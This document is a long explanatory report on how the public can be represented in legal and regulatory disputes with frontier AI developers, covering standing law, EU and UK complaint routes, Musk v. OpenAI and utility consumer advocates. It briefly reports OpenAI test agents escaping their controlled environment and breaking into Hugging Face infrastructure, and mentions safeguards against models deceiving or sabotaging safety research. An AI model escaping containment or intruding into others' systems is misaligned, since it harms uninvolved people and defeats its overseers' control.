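# Representing the public interest in disputes with frontier AI developers

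## Why is the public hard to represent against an AI developer?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Their decisions can affect millions of people, including many who have never used their products. Most of these people have only a little to lose, or face only a risk of losing something. Their interest is diffuse, meaning that many people share it but each has too little at stake to defend it alone. A public representative is anyone, whether an official or a private body, who acts for a diffuse interest in a dispute.

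People who share an interest may still disagree. A household that pays more for electricity because of a new data centre may also enjoy the chatbot that runs there. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula et al., 2026), a study of how governments write AI policy, cites the planning theorist Paul Davidoff's argument that there is no single public interest. A representative speaks for an interest that many people share, but rarely for everybody.

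### The arithmetic of small losses

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard account of the difficulty in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a company overcharges 30 million people by $3 each, or $90 million in total. A customer who sues alone spends $50,000 to get back $3, so nobody sues, and the company keeps the $90 million.

If the customers split the cost of the suit, each would pay less than a fifth of a cent. But someone has to collect the money, and a letter to each customer at 50 cents would cost $15 million, three hundred times the price of the suit. A worse problem is that if the suit succeeds and the company repays everyone, a customer who gave nothing gets the same $3 as one who paid. Each customer therefore has a reason to leave the work to the others, which economists call free riding. Olson argued that this problem grows with the size of the group.

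The company has nobody to free-ride on, and it could spend 1,800 times the price of the lawsuit on its defence before using up the $90 million. Olson's theory also covers the "privileged group", in which at least one member gains enough to pay for the whole effort alone. If one customer had lost $60,000, that customer would have sued, and the other 29,999,999 might have benefited for free. An American class action is designed to produce something similar. A lawyer pays the $50,000 in return for a share of the $90 million, and so has enough at stake to take the case. This works best when the loss has already happened and someone can add it up.

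### What is different about AI

The public's losses from an AI developer's conduct often can't be added up yet. Suppose a developer's carelessness creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would cost 30 million people $3,000 each. The expected loss is $3 a person, or $90 million in all, but on the day the developer takes the risk, no one has lost any money, so a lawsuit looks premature. If the accident happens, the losses will total $90 billion, which may be more than the company can pay, so suing then may be useless. Legislators face a similar problem, which Gaikwad and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report. Officials who act too early can entrench measures that do not work, and officials who wait for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

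The people at risk may not be customers. An overcharged subscriber has a contract with the company, but a household whose electricity bill rises with the demand from data centres may have no dealings with any AI firm. The Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would move those costs to the data centre companies. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed the bill among the subjects of its lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. The same article reports that in July 2026, autonomous agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their controlled environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. People who kept their work on Hugging Face had a stake in that test but had not agreed to it or known about it.

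An overcharged customer can compare the bill with the advertised price, but an AI developer holds the records that would show whether its model is dangerous, such as test results, internal warnings and logs of what its agents did. Outsiders can probe a released model, with limits, but they usually cannot probe one that the company is still testing in-house. The developer, which has the most money at stake, therefore largely decides what anyone else knows.

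### Who can act, and where

Several kinds of public representative can step in when individuals will not. They differ a good deal in their powers and in whom they answer to.

| Role | Acts for | Gets evidence by | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor (in a US state, usually the attorney general, its chief legal officer) | The people of the state | Subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for documents or testimony | Sue or settle; a judge makes the order |
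| Regulator | The purposes its statute sets out | Formal demands for information, sometimes inspections | Write rules and, where the law allows, impose orders and fines |
| Ombudsman | Complainants, free of charge, as an independent investigator | Questions to the company about the complaint | Recommend or order a remedy |
| Consumer advocate | Consumers as a group, at public expense | Requests made as a party to a case | Argue the consumers' side before a regulator or court |
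| Campaign group | Its members and its cause | Public records, insiders, its own tests | Publish, complain, lobby, and sue where a court permits |

The regulator and the ombudsman must hear the company's side because they may have to decide the dispute. The consumer advocate exists partly so that someone involved has no duty to be neutral. Public Citizen, founded in 1971 and with more than a million members and supporters, describes itself as a consumer advocacy organisation, but it is a private nonprofit and belongs with the campaign groups. In *From Principles to Policy*, Branch (2025) testified for it before a committee of the House of Representatives and urged Congress not to override state AI laws. Campaign groups rely mostly on this kind of persuasion, and they cannot make a developer disclose its files unless they first get a case into court.

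An official's duty to protect people also does not give those people a right they can enforce. Gaikwad and colleagues describe a North Carolina framework that directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but creates no enforceable right, so a person whom an agency forgets to notify has no right to invoke. They studied the state's own use of AI, but the distinction also applies to private developers. A duty alone offers little protection, since they also cite a review of public records that could verify the implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements. Their questions for any rule include where a person can complain and who has authority to correct the harm.

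Where a dispute is heard matters as much as who brings it. A court can compel evidence and issue binding orders, but only a party with standing, the legal right to bring that particular claim, can sue. A regulator's proceeding can consider whether a company should be allowed to do something in the future, and may let consumer advocates and campaign groups argue their case. However, the investigation that precedes it can be well under way without the public seeing much of it. For example, Infobae reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, has sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI about security incidents and privacy policies, but gives no further details.

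A negotiated agreement is quicker than a lawsuit and can contain technical detail that no judge would think to order. Its value depends on who signed it and what happens if someone breaches it. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta promised at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. President Trump called the pact "morally binding", but a moral obligation gives nobody a legal claim if a company breaks its promise. By contrast, a state can take a company back to court for breaching a settlement that a judge has approved. The remaining forum is public complaint, which is open to anyone, but in most cases no one has to respond.

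### One dispute from start to finish

Suppose a developer sells an assistant that reads customers' email and books their travel. Before release, the company's testers notice that the assistant occasionally copies a customer's whole address book to an outside server. They log the fault as rare, and the company releases the product. Within a year, fraudsters have the details of 30 million people, most of whom have never used the assistant, and each person loses about $3 replacing cards and passwords.

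A retired nurse gets a call from someone who has private information about her, and works out that it leaked through her nephew's AI assistant. She complains to an ombudsman, which is free. The ombudsman gets the company to delete her record and notices that 400 other letters describe the same problem. A campaign group hears of this, pays an engineer to reproduce the fault on a purchased copy, publishes the result and sends it to the regulator and the attorney general.

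The engineer can show that the fault exists, but only the company's files can show how often it occurs and when the company learned of it. The attorney general therefore subpoenas the test logs and the emails about the release. The company hands over some of them and calls the others trade secrets, and a judge has to rule on that claim before anyone can read the rest. Meanwhile, the regulator asks an independent evaluator to test the assistant under many conditions.

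Then the regulator opens a fact-finding proceeding. The company's expert estimates that the leak reached 2 million people. No victim would pay for a second expert over a $3 loss, but the consumer advocate has a budget for one. That expert uses the same logs and estimates 30 million. At $3 per person, the harm is $6 million by the first estimate and $90 million by the second. The regulator accepts the higher figure.

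The attorney general uses the finding to sue, and the company offers to settle. The nurse never bought anything, so the attorney general has to insist that the payments go to people in the address books as well as to subscribers. The company also agrees to fix the fault and give an outside auditor access for five years, and a judge approves the terms. The campaign group then reads the audit reports and complains again if they stop coming.

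The story makes the public easier to represent than it may be in practice. It has an ombudsman with authority over AI assistants and a consumer advocate who can afford experts, and a real population may have neither. It also begins with a victim. If the testers had found the fault before any fraudster did, there would have been no victim and no letters, and the dispute would have started only if an employee spoke up or a law required the company to report the fault.

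### The money on each side

The company in that story could also have been trying to shape the rules for years before the nurse's phone rang. Lobbying disclosures give a rough measure of this effort, since US law requires companies to report what they spend on influencing the federal government. Infobae reports that from July to September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each and $5.79 million in total. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the total at about $7.5 million, a difference Infobae attributes to accounting methods. By POGO's count, the three companies spent 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier.

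Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Meta has spent on that scale for years, and the steep growth is among the newer firms. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that Anthropic, then newly registered to lobby, spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of 2023. That is about a fortieth of its 2026 figure. Some of this lobbying concerns rules that would let outsiders examine the developers. In 2026, OpenAI lobbied on topics including cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and mechanisms for safety oversight, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

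The number of lobbyists gives a similar picture. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, when Congress had 535 members, according to Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026). *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a Public Citizen analysis, counted 3,570 lobbyists who worked on AI at least once in 2025. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the hiring, and unions, universities and advocacy groups for the other 18%. The split between corporate and other clients is more informative than the total, because Public Citizen takes a side in this debate and its count includes work on data centres and self-driving cars, as well as lobbyists who spent most of their time on other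 subjects.

Washington lobbyists took in almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Civil rights and AI governance groups typically spend in the low six figures, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, which looks at national security. At $200,000 a year, such a group would need more than ten years to match what Anthropic reported for three months. The European evidence is less direct because it compares companies with each other and doesn't cover consumer groups. Kitson (2026), in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*, cites a Financial Times finding that Google, Apple and Amazon each have more meetings with EU officials than any single European company.

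None of these sums covers what developers spend on lawyers, and the side with more money does not always win. According to Branch's testimony, the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a plan to freeze the enforcement of state AI laws, a result one would not expect from a strict reading of Olson. But the plan's supporters then tried to put similar language into a defence bill, and when that also failed, the president signed an executive order in December 2025 that attempts to bar states from regulating AI. A diffuse public can win a vote when the issue is simple and in the news, but it has to win again each time the proposal returns, and the companies have staff whose job is to work on it every time.

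Some of the money in AI politics supports stricter regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Public First, which backs candidates who favour stricter rules, spent more than $63 million on the November 2026 midterm elections, and ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, though many of them held safe seats. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, put more than $445 million into the same elections. Public First may serve the public well in Congress, but it would be poorly placed to lead a complaint against Anthropic, because its money comes in part from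 Anthropic and Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei.

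## Who has the right to speak for the public?

A well-funded campaign group with no ties to the industry may still be unable to sue a developer, because it has to show that it has standing before a judge considers what the company did. American federal courts require the person suing to have suffered an injury or to face one soon. European law lets approved organisations sue without one, and British law entitles certain bodies to a reasoned answer from a regulator.

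### Why an American group needs a victim

In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the US Supreme Court set out the modern test for who can sue in federal court. A plaintiff must have a concrete, personal injury that has already happened or is imminent, the defendant's conduct must have caused it, and a court order must be likely to remedy it. The case concerned a law requiring federal agencies to consult wildlife officials before funding projects that could endanger a species. The government had exempted projects in foreign countries, and a conservation group challenged the exemption under a provision that let "any person" sue. Two of its members had visited Egypt and Sri Lanka, where American-backed projects threatened rare animals, and said they hoped to return some day. The Court found these plans too vague to show an imminent injury. It also held that Congress could not remove the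 injury requirement by letting anyone sue, because a citizen's wish to see the law obeyed is not a personal injury.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) applied the test in a suit against a credit bureau. TransUnion had put a misleading alert on the files of 8,185 people, marking them as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and had sent 1,853 of those files to potential creditors. The Court let those 1,853 people seek damages over the alert but not the other 6,332, because nobody outside the company had seen their files. A serious and imminent risk of future harm can support a request for an injunction, a court order to stop, but cannot by itself support a claim for damages.

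Most people at risk from an AI developer are in the same position as the 6,332 class members who lacked standing in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $3,000 loss, nobody exposed to the risk could claim damages in federal court before the accident. They could get an injunction only by showing that the accident was imminent, and the developer holds the test results that might show this.

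Under *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977), a group can sue over its members' injuries if at least one member could have sued, the case relates to the group's purpose, and the members do not have to take part individually. Under *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a group cannot create an injury of its own by spending money to oppose the defendant. Having more members improves a group's chance of finding one who could sue, but does not remove that requirement.

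State courts set their own rules on who can sue, and California's were once much looser. Its Unfair Competition Law used to let anyone sue on behalf of the general public, even if they hadn't been injured. Businesses complained that lawyers were using it to extract settlements over trivial breaches, and in 2004 voters passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. The attorney general can still sue without such a loss.

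### The state as plaintiff

American states can also sue in federal court as *parens patriae*, Latin for "parent of the country". In *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), Puerto Rico accused Virginia apple growers of turning away its workers in favour of foreign ones. Fewer than a thousand jobs were at stake, but the Supreme Court let Puerto Rico sue because a state has an interest of its own in the health and prosperity of its people. The state must do more than represent particular private parties, and the harm must reach a substantial part of the population, counting indirect effects. A widespread harm is therefore easier for a state to sue over, even though it is harder for a private party.

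*Parens patriae* lets a state bring a case, but the state must still identify a law that the defendant broke. Most often it uses a consumer-protection statute, which bans deceptive or unfair business practices. In its complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's office states that it may enforce Florida's statute "in the public interest" and has determined that this action serves that interest. These statutes usually let attorneys general gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. For example, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed documents from OpenAI in an investigation under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

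A state can also sue over a risk. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right the whole community shares. The court hearing the case has yet to decide whether the state's theory is sound. A private group could have brought the unfair-practices claim only if the group itself had lost money or property. California's Supreme Court reads that requirement more generously than the federal courts would. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), it held that staff time diverted to countering a harmful practice can count as a loss.

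The weakness of this route is that almost nobody can make an attorney general use it. The office has a limited budget and many other duties, and in 43 states the attorney general is an elected politician. A citizen who thinks the office has neglected a case can complain, vote for someone else or look for another plaintiff.

### Europe's approved organisations

The European Union has tried to solve the problem of the missing victim by choosing plaintiffs in advance. Under Directive 2020/1828, each member state designates "qualified entities", usually consumer associations, which can bring representative actions on behalf of many consumers. To sue in another member state, an entity must have worked publicly for consumers for at least 12 months, be a non-profit, be free of influence from traders with an economic interest in the case, and disclose where its money comes from.

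A qualified entity can ask for an injunction without signing up consumers, and without proving that any consumer lost anything or that the company was careless. The directive covers breaches that "harm or may harm" consumers' collective interests, so a European association could probably bring the kind of claim that failed in *Lujan*, if the breach concerned consumers. Compensation is harder to obtain. Each state decides whether its own consumers have to opt in or are included unless they opt out, but consumers who live elsewhere always have to opt in. Someone has to find the consumers who must opt in, so Olson's problem of the 50-cent letter applies again.

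Representative actions can enforce only the EU laws listed in the directive's annex. Article 110 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, adds the Act to that list, but it is unsettled how far such actions can be used over frontier models. The Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise the makers of general-purpose models and enforce their duties, so a national judge may be reluctant to rule on those duties.

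Article 80 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows people to appoint a non-profit active in data protection to complain to a regulator or go to court for them. Member states may also let such a body act without anyone appointing it. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Federation of German Consumer Organisations could sue Meta without identifying anyone whose rights Meta had infringed. The GDPR protects anyone whose data a company handles, customer or not, so it would cover the nurse whose details leaked through her nephew's assistant. It would be much less useful against a developer whose model escaped from a test without touching personal data.

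Winning a case against a company does not guarantee that it will pay. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner et al., 2026), a study of 43 disputes, describes how several European data protection authorities fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company. Clearview has largely avoided paying by arguing that it has no establishment or clients in the EU. Most frontier developers would struggle to make that argument, since they sell to European customers and several have offices there.

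### Britain's right to an answer

Britain has given some organisations a more modest right, to make a super-complaint about a whole market or type of service. The regulator must answer it publicly. Two laws matter most for technology companies.

| | Enterprise Act 2002 | Online Safety Act 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Ofcom, the communications regulator |
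| Who may complain | Consumer bodies that a minister has designated, such as Which? and Citizens Advice | Expert bodies that represent users or the public and are independent of the services Ofcom regulates |
| Subject | Features of a UK market that appear to harm consumers significantly | Features of online services, or conduct by their providers, that cause significant harm or pose a material risk of it |
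| Deadline | A reasoned reply within 90 days | Up to 30 days to decide whether the complaint qualifies, then normally 90 days to reply |

In September 2018, Citizens Advice complained to the CMA that companies were charging loyal customers more than new ones for mobile phones, broadband, home insurance, mortgages and savings. In December the CMA replied, estimating that the practice cost customers about £4 billion a year. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates insurers, banned it in home and motor insurance from January 2022. The complaint cost far less than a lawsuit, and no customer had to prove a loss. But a regulator may reply that it will do nothing, as long as it gives reasons, and the complainant gets no access to the companies' files.

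Both laws could apply to some AI products. If subscriptions to AI assistants became hard to cancel, Which? could complain to the CMA about the market. The Online Safety Act covers the risk of harm as well as harm itself, and it also protects people who don't use the service. Ofcom will accept a complaint about a single provider only if the matter is particularly important or affects a particularly large number of people. A complaint about a popular chatbot might well meet that test. However, the Act regulates services on which people search or share content, so it doesn't cover a dangerous experiment inside a laboratory.

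### Musk v. OpenAI

OpenAI raised a different question of standing because it began as a charity. A charity has no owners, and OpenAI was meant to benefit all of humanity, so if its directors abandon its purpose, nobody loses their own property. American law traditionally left enforcement to the attorney general, which protects charities from constant lawsuits from the public but leaves them unsupervised if the office is busy or uninterested.

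Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued, alleging that its leaders had turned a charity into a business for private gain. By then he owned a competitor, xAI, which gave him the money for a long lawsuit and a motive unrelated to the public interest.

Musk also asked California to join the case, and in April 2025 the state declined. Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025) reports that the attorney general's office said Musk had not shown that joining would benefit the public and appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. Two months earlier, a group led by Musk had offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI. Musk's lawyer replied that Musk would not want to buy it if the nonprofit structure stayed in place. MLex's *Musk may seek state judicial review of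 California AG's choice* (2025) quotes his lawyers' complaint to the federal judge that the refusal "prevents due representation of the People's interest". That argument assumes the people's interest was the same as Musk's, which the state doubted.

Musk therefore needed standing of his own. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* sets out how the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dealt with this in January 2026. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court had extended the right to sue beyond the attorney general to people with a "special interest" in a charity, such as its trustees. A later California case let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles, over its failure to properly fill a professorship in surgery that the donor had funded. As a donor who said he had given on conditions, Musk fell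 into the same category, which excludes members of the public, however much they care about the charity's mission.

OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had not made the cash donations himself. The money had passed through a fiscal sponsor and through donor-advised funds, accounts whose managers legally own the money once a donor pays it in. The judge was not persuaded, because Musk had advised the funds to give to OpenAI and they had done so. She wrote that denying standing on that ground would make a large share of charitable trusts harder to enforce.

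By the time of the trial in spring 2026, Musk's case against OpenAI had narrowed to two claims: breach of charitable trust, and unjust enrichment, which means that OpenAI had unfairly kept a benefit at Musk's expense. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury's verdict would be advisory, leaving the decision to the judge. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), they stopped at the first question on the form, whether Musk had sued too late. They decided he had, and the judge accepted their answer.

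The time limits were three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, so the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022. The cut-off for the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach was November 2021, because Musk had added the company to the case later. Musk said he had not known the full extent of the breach until 2023, when a $10 billion investment from Microsoft removed the cap on investors' profits. OpenAI pointed out that it had openly created its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk promised to appeal. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language commentary, the judge had not yet granted the separate judgment Musk wanted so that he could appeal at once, and antitrust claims and mediation were continuing.

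So nobody has ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. California was not a party to the lawsuit, so the verdict does not stop the state from raising that question, and state law gives the attorney general ten years to bring such a claim. But the state had reached its own agreement with OpenAI before the verdict. The lawsuit may have helped the public most by bringing out evidence. In private notes from 2017, which no campaign group could have obtained by asking, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", meaning Musk.

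### What groups do without a right to sue

Groups that cannot sue can still urge an official who can to act. The Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025) reported that more than 50 organisations, led by LatinoProsperity and the San Francisco Foundation, petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in April 2025 to stop OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its nonprofit and "not selling it". Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* made the coalition's case to Bonta and to the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated.

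The coalition, called EyesOnOpenAI, describes itself as one of the driving forces behind California's investigation and OpenAI's decision to keep its nonprofit, though former employees and Musk were also applying pressure at the time. In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI (2026) used evidence from the Musk trial to ask Bonta to reopen the agreement and commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets. It wrote again later that month, after the verdict. According to Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*, the second letter concerned a contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and three other current or former leaders held shares. The coalition wanted Bonta to make OpenAI hand over the relevant documents, which the coalition had no power to do itself.

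The Midas Project, a small AI watchdog, tried to get California's SB 53 enforced. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and only the attorney general can sue over a breach. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the group's allegation that OpenAI broke the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards to keep such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the group found no sign that OpenAI had used them.

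OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a high-risk model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that its wording was ambiguous. It also said it had no definitive test for this kind of autonomy and relied on indirect ones, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not triggered. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous work. The disagreement was partly about the meaning of OpenAI's own wording and partly about the model's abilities, which OpenAI had tested itself. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, whereas a British super-complaint would have had a deadline.

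Groups can also help people who do have standing. Mint's *Legal challenges mount for Sam Altman's OpenAI* reports that by mid-2026, several families were suing OpenAI over suicides or violence they linked to ChatGPT, including relatives of people killed in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Pi and colleagues describe how public-interest groups coordinated similar lawsuits against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over harm to teenagers. The company restricted minors' access to its chats before any court had decided a case, which also benefited children whose families had not sued. This approach works only after someone has been seriously harmed.

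The easiest way to take part in someone else's lawsuit is to file an amicus brief, a written argument from an outsider that a court may consider. Encode, a nonprofit that had helped draft SB 53, filed one in the Musk case supporting some of his arguments. An amicus cannot demand evidence, question witnesses or appeal.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Filing the brief exposed Encode to a subpoena from OpenAI. A party to an American lawsuit can subpoena outsiders who may hold relevant evidence, and in 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported that a sheriff's deputy served one at the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer. OpenAI sought information about Encode's funders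 and its contacts with Musk and, Calvin said, its communications with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Encode had sided with Musk in court. Kwon said having a sheriff serve legal papers was routine. He also raised "transparency questions" about the Midas Project, accusing it of forming suddenly around the time Musk sued. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, replied that the organization was 19 months old and had never taken money from Musk.

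Kwon's reason fits the questions about funding, since it was fair to ask an organisation that had filed a brief who was paying for it, but it explains the other demands less well. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* reports that, according to Johnston, OpenAI also asked his group to name every former employee and congressional office it had spoken to and to hand over every message about the restructuring. These demands came while California and Delaware were deciding whether to approve the restructuring. Johnston suspected that the timing was deliberate, though he offered no proof. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Weeks later, Johnston said that insurance brokers were refusing to cover the Midas Project because of press coverage of the dispute. Such disputes can greatly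 reduce what a group with a handful of staff is able to do, even if it has nothing to hide.

### How 43 disputes turned out

Pi and colleagues studied what such efforts achieve across many kinds of AI. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, for words such as "lawsuit", "petition" and "strike", and got 296 results. After adding cases from two earlier studies and the press and removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates. They kept disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable company or authority, and stopped adding cases when new ones no longer changed their categories. One researcher coded all 43 resulting cases, and two others each checked half. The checkers disagreed with the first coder on 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed evidence, and they settled these together.

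Public-interest groups took part in 31 of the 43 disputes, affected individuals in 25, professional or labour groups in 14, and regulators in 12. A dispute can appear in more than one row. Thirty disputes produced some real change, seven were still unresolved, and six ended with a symbolic response or none. Comparing disputes with and without affected individuals gives a rough idea of how much their participation matters to the outcome.

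| Outcome | Affected individuals took part (25 cases) | They did not (18 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation or restitution | 6 | 1 |
| Change in policy or institutional practice | 9 | 6 |
| Abandonment of the system or plan | 9 | 7 |
| Symbolic response or none | 3 | 3 |

Almost all the money went to disputes with a victim, but policy changes were about as common in disputes without one. That fits the legal rules, since a campaign group rarely has a loss to recover. The numbers are small, though, and the researchers chose cases that were well documented and varied, so complaints that failed quietly would be especially easy to miss. The results therefore don't show how often an ordinary complaint succeeds.

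Only a few of the cases challenged how frontier developers build their models. Writers whose books Anthropic had copied from pirate libraries obtained a settlement of at least $1.5 billion. A hunger strike outside Anthropic and a 2023 open letter asking all laboratories to pause their largest experiments got a symbolic response or none. The writers could point to particular books and a copyright statute, while the protesters feared something that had not happened and wanted the industry to give up its central business. Pi and colleagues suggest that such protesters may get further by first collecting evidence and securing procedural rights.

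Their example of that approach comes from Idaho, where disabled people were fighting cuts to their care budgets. The state said the formula behind the cuts was a trade secret. The claimants instead argued that, whatever the formula was, the state had given them no fair chance to contest its results. They succeeded, and in 2017 they secured a court-mandated replacement for the system. Idaho had still not finished replacing it in 2026.

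## What have consumer advocates and ombudsmen achieved in other industries?

The Idaho claimants had to sue before they could properly contest the formula that cut their care. Electricity customers in most American states are in a better position, because a power company that wants to raise its prices has to justify them to a regulator, and a publicly funded lawyer argues the customers' side. Economists now have enough of these cases to estimate how much the lawyers save customers.

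### How a utility advocate contests a price rise

An electricity company usually has a monopoly on the wires in its area, so a state public utility commission regulates its prices. The commission adds up the company's reasonable expenses and a fair return on its shareholders' investment, then sets prices that cover the total. If shareholders have invested $1.75 billion, raising the return from 10% to 11% adds $17.5 million a year to customers' bills.

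Few households would hire a lawyer to contest their share of a utility rate increase. *Perilous Proxies* (Stein 2012) traces the first independent state utility consumer advocate to Maryland in 1924, but most states created theirs in the 1970s and 1980s, when fuel costs were pushing up bills. By 2012 all but five states had one, although in some the attorney general did the job.

Florida's Office of Public Counsel dates from 1974. Littlechild (2006), in *Stipulations, the Consumer Advocate and Utility Regulation in Florida*, describes how its cases run:

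1. The company files a request for higher prices, with testimony to support it. The commission can also open a case itself if it thinks the company is earning too much, and the advocate can press it to do so.
2. The advocate joins the case as a party, usually within a month. It can then demand documents and sworn answers from the company, and it can read the commission's own files.
3. The advocate hires experts for that case, and they file testimony of their own.
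4. In about the fourth month, the two sides start to negotiate seriously. They sometimes reach a deal the night before the hearing.
5. If they don't settle, the commission holds a hearing about five months after the case began, and each side cross-examines the other's witnesses.
6. The commission issues a written decision, which the advocate can challenge in court.

An Illinois case shows why expert testimony matters. In 2006 Commonwealth Edison asked the state utility commission for another $337 million a year, based on an 11% return. The Citizens Utility Board, a nonprofit that the state created to represent customers, hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for a much lower return. The commission's staff suggested 10.19%, and the commission chose 10.045%, according to *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013).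 The commission did not adopt the expert's figure, but it couldn't simply ignore the testimony, because a court can overturn a decision that has no reasonable basis in the evidence.

Advocates do this with few staff. In the early 2000s, Florida's office had about 15 people and $2.5 million a year, while the commission had 386 people and $27 million. An office that small has to choose its cases, and it tends to choose those with the most money at stake.

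### California pays groups that help

A state can also pay private groups to do this work. California's Public Utilities Commission has done so since the 1980s, and The Utility Reform Network, a nonprofit, has been one of the main recipients.

A group that wants payment must give notice within 30 days of the first procedural conference, with an estimate of its costs. It must also show financial hardship. An organisation meets that test if each member's stake is small compared with the cost of taking part, which is close to Olson's definition of the problem. After the commission decides the case, the group has 60 days to submit its bill. The commission approves payment only for a "substantial contribution", meaning it adopted at least some of the group's facts, legal arguments or recommendations. The utility pays the award and recovers the money from its customers, so the group doesn't have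 to solicit them for it. If 5 million customers share a $500,000 award, each pays 10 cents.

This is hard on small groups, which work for months or years before they are paid and may get nothing if the commission rejects their arguments. The commission also decides how much to pay people who may have spent the whole case criticising it. California has a similar scheme for insurance. An opinion article in the Daily Journal accused the state's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, of rewriting the scheme's rules to weaken Consumer Watchdog, the leading group in insurance rate cases and his most persistent critic.

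### Do advocates lower electricity bills?

Fremeth and colleagues collected 1,349 major price reviews, covering 186 electricity companies from 1980 to 2007. Because states with an advocate may differ from other states in many ways, the researchers compared each state's decisions before and after it created an advocate, adjusting for interest rates, fuel costs, party politics and other influences.

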